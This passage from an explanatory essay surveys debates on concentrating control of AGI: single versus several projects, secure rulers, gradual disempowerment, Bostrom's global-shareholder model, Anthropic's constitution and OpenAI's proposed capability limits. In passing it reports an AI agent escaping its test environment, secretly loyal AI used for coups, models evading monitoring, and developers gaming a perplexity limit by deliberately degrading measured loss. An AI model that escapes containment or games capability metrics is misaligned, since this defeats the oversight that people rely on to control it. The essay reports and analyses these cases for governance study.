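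Thiel's interests do not make him wrong about world government. Caplan had reached a similar conclusion without invoking the Antichrist, and Bostrom himself had given several of the reasons for it. Lichtenberg's complaint about closing the debate is a stronger objection than Thiel's interests, because it applies whatever his motives are. Thiel told Robinson that he used dramatic language to make people ask neglected questions, but calling his opponents legionnaires of the Antichrist makes them less likely to answer.

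Thiel's position on China may also conflict with his opposition to a world state. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026 he accused Pope Leo XIV of indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because the pope's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States down. Wanting America to stay ahead is consistent with opposing a world state if AI brings only ordinary economic and military benefits. But if AI gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the winner could become the world power Thiel fears, with nowhere beyond its control. Refusing to sign treaties would not prevent that, and might make it more likely by leaving the race as the only way to settle who controls the technology.

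### Influence on government

Thiel has unusually good access to the American government. According to Lichtenberg, Thiel was an early supporter of Donald Trump and paid for much of J. D. Vance's Senate campaign. The National Catholic Reporter reports that Vance, now vice president, once worked for an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and that Vance credits Thiel in his 2026 memoir with a large part in his conversion to Catholicism.

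Through these ties Thiel could put his argument to people in power, but they are not evidence that Vance accepts it or that it has changed a law or a treaty. An administration may dislike international regulation for the same economic and nationalist reasons that other governments had long before anyone cited Bostrom. Thiel's religious influence also has limits. When he repeated his lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, the Catholic universities first associated with them denied any official involvement. Showing an effect on policy would require finding an official who rejected a particular agreement because it might lead to a world state, and who had not already opposed it on other grounds.

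## 2024–2026: One AI project or several

While Thiel was accusing AI safety researchers of preparing the way for a world dictatorship, many of them were becoming more worried about that danger themselves. Most of their research had dealt with AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. From 2024, more of them asked what would happen if a handful of people built an AI that obeyed them perfectly. Some concluded that several competing AI projects would be safer than one, while others still thought a single controller was less dangerous. By the end of 2026, Bostrom and two leading AI companies had proposed ways to avoid the worst risks of both approaches.

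### Why an obedient machine might not be enough

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence. A few months later, an essay on the EA Forum asked what such a victory would mean for everyone else. It compared a single winning project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The ring offers its owner the power to dominate the world, but corrupts even people who want to use it for good. The essay deliberately gave only one side of the argument, and accepted that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option.

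One objection in the essay applies even if the project behaves well. Countries, organisations and individuals would suddenly keep their independence only as long as the project allowed it. Some might end up richer and happier, but they would still be unfree, like a slave with a kind master. The comparison comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that people are free only if nobody has the power to dominate them. Companies that sell useful goods and movements that persuade people also gain influence, but they leave others able to refuse.

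On Pettit's view, Yudkowsky's Sysop is objectionable because it could interfere with people, even though it would choose not to.

The essay's other main objection was that a single project could become corrupt. People behave well partly because they need the cooperation and approval of others. A project that needed neither would escape that pressure, and its power would attract people who wanted to take it over. Yudkowsky had answered Acton by saying that a machine need not share human weaknesses, but this answer fails if the machine takes orders from humans. If there were several projects, each would still have to consider how the others might react, unless they colluded.

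The writer later thought that discussion of these risks had become healthier, and preferred to refer readers to more substantial research. By then, that research included Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes how a small group could seize power using loyal AI workers, secretly loyal systems or exclusive access to advanced AI.

### Whether a merger would slow the race

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared merging all Western AGI development with the existing competition. The most obvious benefit of merging is that Western companies would stop racing each other, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had suggested in 2013. Forethought argued that this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make developers safer, because they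 scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want a safe product.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A merged project could move faster by pooling all the West's computing power. Surprisingly, that speed might reduce the danger by giving the project the kind of healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

Suppose separate American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If merging the companies' projects cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would grow from six months to twelve. But China might respond by merging its own projects. If it then reached AGI in 22 months, the American lead would be only four months, and both countries would have less time to prepare.

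Forethought listed other reasons the lead might not grow. One large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several smaller ones. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a long lead.

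### Keeping the models safe from thieves

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help to strengthen them, so a merger should make a model's weights harder to steal.

But a thief would also have more to gain from a merged project. A project that openly aimed at dominance might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. Spies would also have more ways in if the merged project employed more people and used more buildings than all the separate companies together.

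Forethought saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, though it admitted that its researchers were not security experts. They thought a merger might do more to protect models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources to overcome strong defences and would have the strongest reason to try.

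### Power over everyone outside

The strongest argument against a merger was that it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no rival laboratory would have the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, since companies now release powerful models to the public partly because a competitor will if they don't. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and leave everyone else further behind.

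A merger would also tie the project more closely to the government. The president could supervise one project much more closely than five. The project would gain access to the powers of the state, and each would be less able to check the other. Anyone who wanted to build an AI with a secret loyalty would have fewer outside experts to fool.

Careful design might reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought pointed out that these rules would be policies, which a government can cancel, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive. Its researchers had also seen no plan explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

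### A tentative no

Forethought concluded that merging AI projects into one was "probably net bad", but held this view loosely and told readers not to be very confident of the opposite. Its researchers thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

Their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at less than 10%. Even a merger that removed this danger entirely would lower the chance of disaster by less than ten percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by twelve points, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would do more harm than good. Someone who agreed with everything Forethought wrote about power, but put the risk of misalignment at 40% and thought the same merger would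 halve it, would expect it to lower that risk by 20 points, and so would accept it.

Some people thought the question pointless because a single project would emerge anyway. One reason to expect this is the rising cost of training. Forethought answered that high costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and earns $300 billion, two companies could each spend the $100 billion, split the income and still make a profit of $50 billion each.

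Another reason, which Bostrom gave, is that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage when AI takes over AI research. Forethought took this risk seriously but thought governments could prevent it. They could, for example, make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. (Effective computing power includes the savings from better algorithms.) This rule would limit the gap even if progress became very fast, because rivals would receive better models as soon as the leader improved its own. It would work only while the government could still enforce it, so the government would have to act before the leader was far ahead.

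### The case for a secure ruler

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong argued that concentrating control of AI among very few people might be the safest realistic choice. The argument starts from the predictions that the first AGIs will probably follow instructions and that one person or a small group may well end up giving those instructions.

It then claims that most people wish others more good than harm, though often only slightly more, and that their behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Past rulers were in bad circumstances. They had rivals, some faced death or torture if they lost power, and they needed their subjects' labour, which gave them a reason to exploit people. Their officials also lied to them. In the late 1950s, a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised to triple his region's meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed afterwards.

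A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, and he could get honest advice whenever he asked for it. He could make everyone on Earth rich while giving up almost nothing, so even a little goodwill might be enough for him to do it. He would also have centuries to reflect and to hear criticism that could not hurt him. On this account, people are corrupted by the struggle for power, so a ruler whose power was secure would tend to become better.

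The contributor's admittedly rough guess was a 90% to 99% chance that the outcome would be good or very good if one person gained lasting control, and a 1% to 10% chance that it would be very bad, mainly because a truly sadistic person might win. The contributor preferred a small group to one ruler, and would rather nobody built such machines until people understood them better.

The economic argument is the strongest part of this case. Leopold II's regime brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber, and a ruler whose machines could make anything would not need rubber or forced labour. The claim that a secure ruler would improve morally is much weaker. Critics replied that comfort often makes people complacent and that much moral progress comes from hardship. One compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and doubted that such a child would ever grow up. Another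 noted that many rich people are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might reshape a whole culture to make it admire him.

A machine adviser far more intelligent than the ruler might lead him towards kindness, or towards almost any religion or ideology, depending on how its makers had built it. The defence also applies only once a ruler is secure, and the contributor accepted that the struggle for power favours worse people and makes them worse still. Reflection might also make a cruel person more consistently cruel. No ruler has ever held such power, so the estimate of 90% cannot be tested against history. Even if the estimate is right, Pettit's objection still stands, because people would depend on one man's goodwill.

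### One controller, three or a hundred

The rest of the defence is about the alternative, in which obedient AGI spreads widely. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, this would create a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Someone could secretly improve their AI and weapons, then attack first and probably win. Threats of retaliation would not deter such an attack.

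An opponent in the 2026 debate answered that defences improve along with weapons, so a weapon that could threaten today's world might fail against tomorrow's. The reply, which Bostrom had also made in his paper on the urn of inventions, was that it takes only one weapon that nobody can defend against. Preventing that would require watching everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid.

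The strength of this argument depends on the number of controllers. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being someone who would use AI to do terrible harm. With one controller, the risk is 5%, because nobody could stop him. With three, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to about 14%, but the other two might stop him. Three controllers are safer than one if a dangerous controller would fail more than about two-thirds of the time. With a hundred controllers, about five would be dangerous, and each would have to fail about 99% of the time to bring the total risk down to 5%.

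The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The LessWrong defence is mainly a warning against giving everyone an AI that could invent new weapons. Forethought was comparing one project with a few, and a government could plausibly supervise a few. Someone could consistently oppose both a single project and unrestricted access to the most dangerous systems. But the arithmetic depends on a few rivals restraining each other. If they fought, or cut corners to win, three projects might be worse than one even if none of their controllers was wicked.

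### Losing influence without a coup

Both sides of that debate assume that some humans will stay in charge. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues questioned this in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their future little by little, without a coup, a rebellious machine or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Their argument starts from the fact that large institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, and institutions might gradually stop serving what people want while still appearing to work well.

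A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money if unhappy citizens strike or emigrate. If most of its revenue came from taxes on automated companies instead, it could ignore those citizens and lose little revenue. Some states that depend on oil revenue already come close to this. People could still vote, but they might get their news from AI systems, and the companies that owned those systems could pay for political campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people's losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture would make each other worse.

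This revives Bostrom's 2004 worry that competition might remove what people value without anyone choosing it. He was writing about a distant economy of digital minds, while Kulveit and colleagues were writing about companies and governments that already exist. Several competing AI projects would not prevent the problem and might speed it up, because a company or country that kept humans in important jobs would fall behind those that didn't.

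Even if AI obeys the people who own the companies and elect the governments, they can't simply tell it to stop, because each owner faces the same problem as the farmers around Alexander's lake. An owner who insists on human managers loses money, and the other owners carry on. A single authority could order everyone to slow down together, but if it had an AI workforce, it would also need people less than any other institution. How far this process has gone is hard to measure, because an institution that no longer needs people may keep serving them for years out of habit or law.

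### Bostrom's company with the whole world as shareholders

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed a way to develop AGI that needs no world authority. One or more companies would do the work, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies. Bostrom described this as "basically the status quo" and offered it as an option for comparison, without being strongly convinced of it.

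Bostrom relied on property rights because courts and governments have long experience protecting them, while a new institution designed for AGI might fail under pressure. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. If Chinese investors owned part of the leading American company, for example, they would share in its success and might feel less need to race against it. He suggested that any one foreign country might own up to about 20%.

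Investors could get very different amounts of control. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has a thousand. Everyone could buy class A shares, while founders and other important parties might get class C shares. Suppose a company had 900 class A shares, 90 class B shares and 10 class C shares. The class C shareholders would get 1% of the profit and about 85% of the votes. Bostrom wanted to spread both profit and votes widely, but the same structure would let a company share its profits with the world while a few people kept control.

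Bostrom also compared the plan with a nationalised American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimated a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If only Americans owned the project, in equal parts, 4.2% of humanity would hold all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. Ownership of the open company would be slightly more equal, though still extremely unequal. The poorest people would have almost no direct say, but governments and charities could buy shares for them.

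Courts and the host government would enforce the arrangement. The government could block dangerous products or stop development, but would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make those promises harder to break, Bostrom suggested putting some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States cheated. He also imagined a mechanism for several parties to jointly disable important hardware remotely.

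Any investor could sell, but would get only money and would still have to live with whatever the company did. The courts' protection is also weakest when shareholders need it most, because a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both the courts and its shareholders. A government that controlled such a company could ignore its promises.

Bostrom took no position on whether there should be one company or several, but the choice largely determines whether the result could be a singleton under his 2005 definition. With a single company, governments would help it gain a big lead, deny its competitors advanced chips and let it buy those companies. If the lead became decisive, the company or its host country could stop any challenger and take control of taxes and territory. With several companies, no singleton need form as long as none gains a decisive lead.

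Governments could also run a project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined this idea, but Forethought called the series a work in progress and had no plans to continue it. One model was Intelsat, an international body that built commercial communication satellites. Members would treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a weapon, and a suitable voting system might persuade the United States to lead. In an interview about the series, Forethought also asked whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. A coalition would be fairer to its members than a project run by one country, but if it kept everyone else from building AGI, it would be hard to distinguish from a singleton.

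### A machine that refuses

Anthropic tried to put a safeguard into the AI itself. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its AI, Claude, a long document used in training that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The constitution asks Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, gain extreme power by illegitimate means.

People who seized power in the past needed many others to carry out their orders. If AI replaces those people, nobody is left to refuse, so the constitution asks Claude to refuse as some of them might have. To judge whether power is legitimate, it says Claude should consider how somebody is getting it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should never help with the most extreme and flagrant attempts to seize power illegitimately, however good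 the arguments for them sound. The constitution also says that helping many different people on their own terms can help keep power balanced and let society reflect more interests.

This directly addresses the problem Shulman described in 2010, of a ruler staffing an army with copies of one loyal mind. But copies that refuse, like copies that obey, would probably all act the same way in the same situation. The safeguard therefore depends on whether the training worked and whether somebody can trick the model into thinking that an order is legitimate.

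Anthropic enforces the constitution through training, and could rewrite it. Anybody who wanted to seize power could use a different company's model, or download one and remove its safeguards. The constitution therefore protects only against people who depend on Claude. It would not create a singleton under Bostrom's two tests, since it gives nobody the power to defeat rivals or to tax them. But if every developer gave its AI the same rule and the rule held, the result would be rather like the worldwide moral code that Bostrom gave as an example in 2005, and AIs would follow it more reliably than people.

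### Agreed limits on superintelligence

In 2015 Altman proposed that five people should govern the project that built AGI. In 2026 his company, OpenAI, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the safer future is "one where power is broadly distributed". On 30 November that year, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but that there should also be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

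OpenAI wanted the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI could become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that each limit could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

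OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Pachocki proposed that developers should not go below an agreed perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

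Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought such a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down, partly because developers could cheat. They pointed out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If words containing Z make up 0.5% of a text, and a model with a perplexity of 8 learns to give each of them a probability of one in a million instead of one in eight, its perplexity rises to about 8.5. The model would then measure as noticeably worse, though it could still do nearly everything it did before.

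Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own record of loss and offered to work on shared measures. He wrote that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes in detail.

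Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, which can greatly improve it without changing the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

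Kaplan also thought developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, as in the example of the letter Z. His last objection was that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to give a model goals that nobody intended. According to 凤凰网科技, he also wanted to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

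Better measurements would not solve the problem of enforcement. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly answered the question of checking. It said the company planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk staff. Outside evaluators could expose a company that broke its commitments, but could not force it to comply.

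As the proposal stands, any company could leave the agreement by training a better model. OpenAI said it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. If so, a company can hold back alone for a while, but it has the same reason to stop holding back as each of the two arming states. A penalty would change this, and governments are the most likely to be able to impose one.

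A voluntary agreement among companies would not be a singleton, because its members could defy it and it would control nothing else. Worldwide enforcement would come closer, because an authority that could stop anyone from building a more capable AI could probably prevent most threats to its own supremacy. That is the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. The authority would not need the second, control over matters such as taxes and territory, which it could leave to states. But the limits on AI capability are supposed to loosen over time, and whoever decided when to raise them would also decide how powerful the next machines could be and who could build them first.
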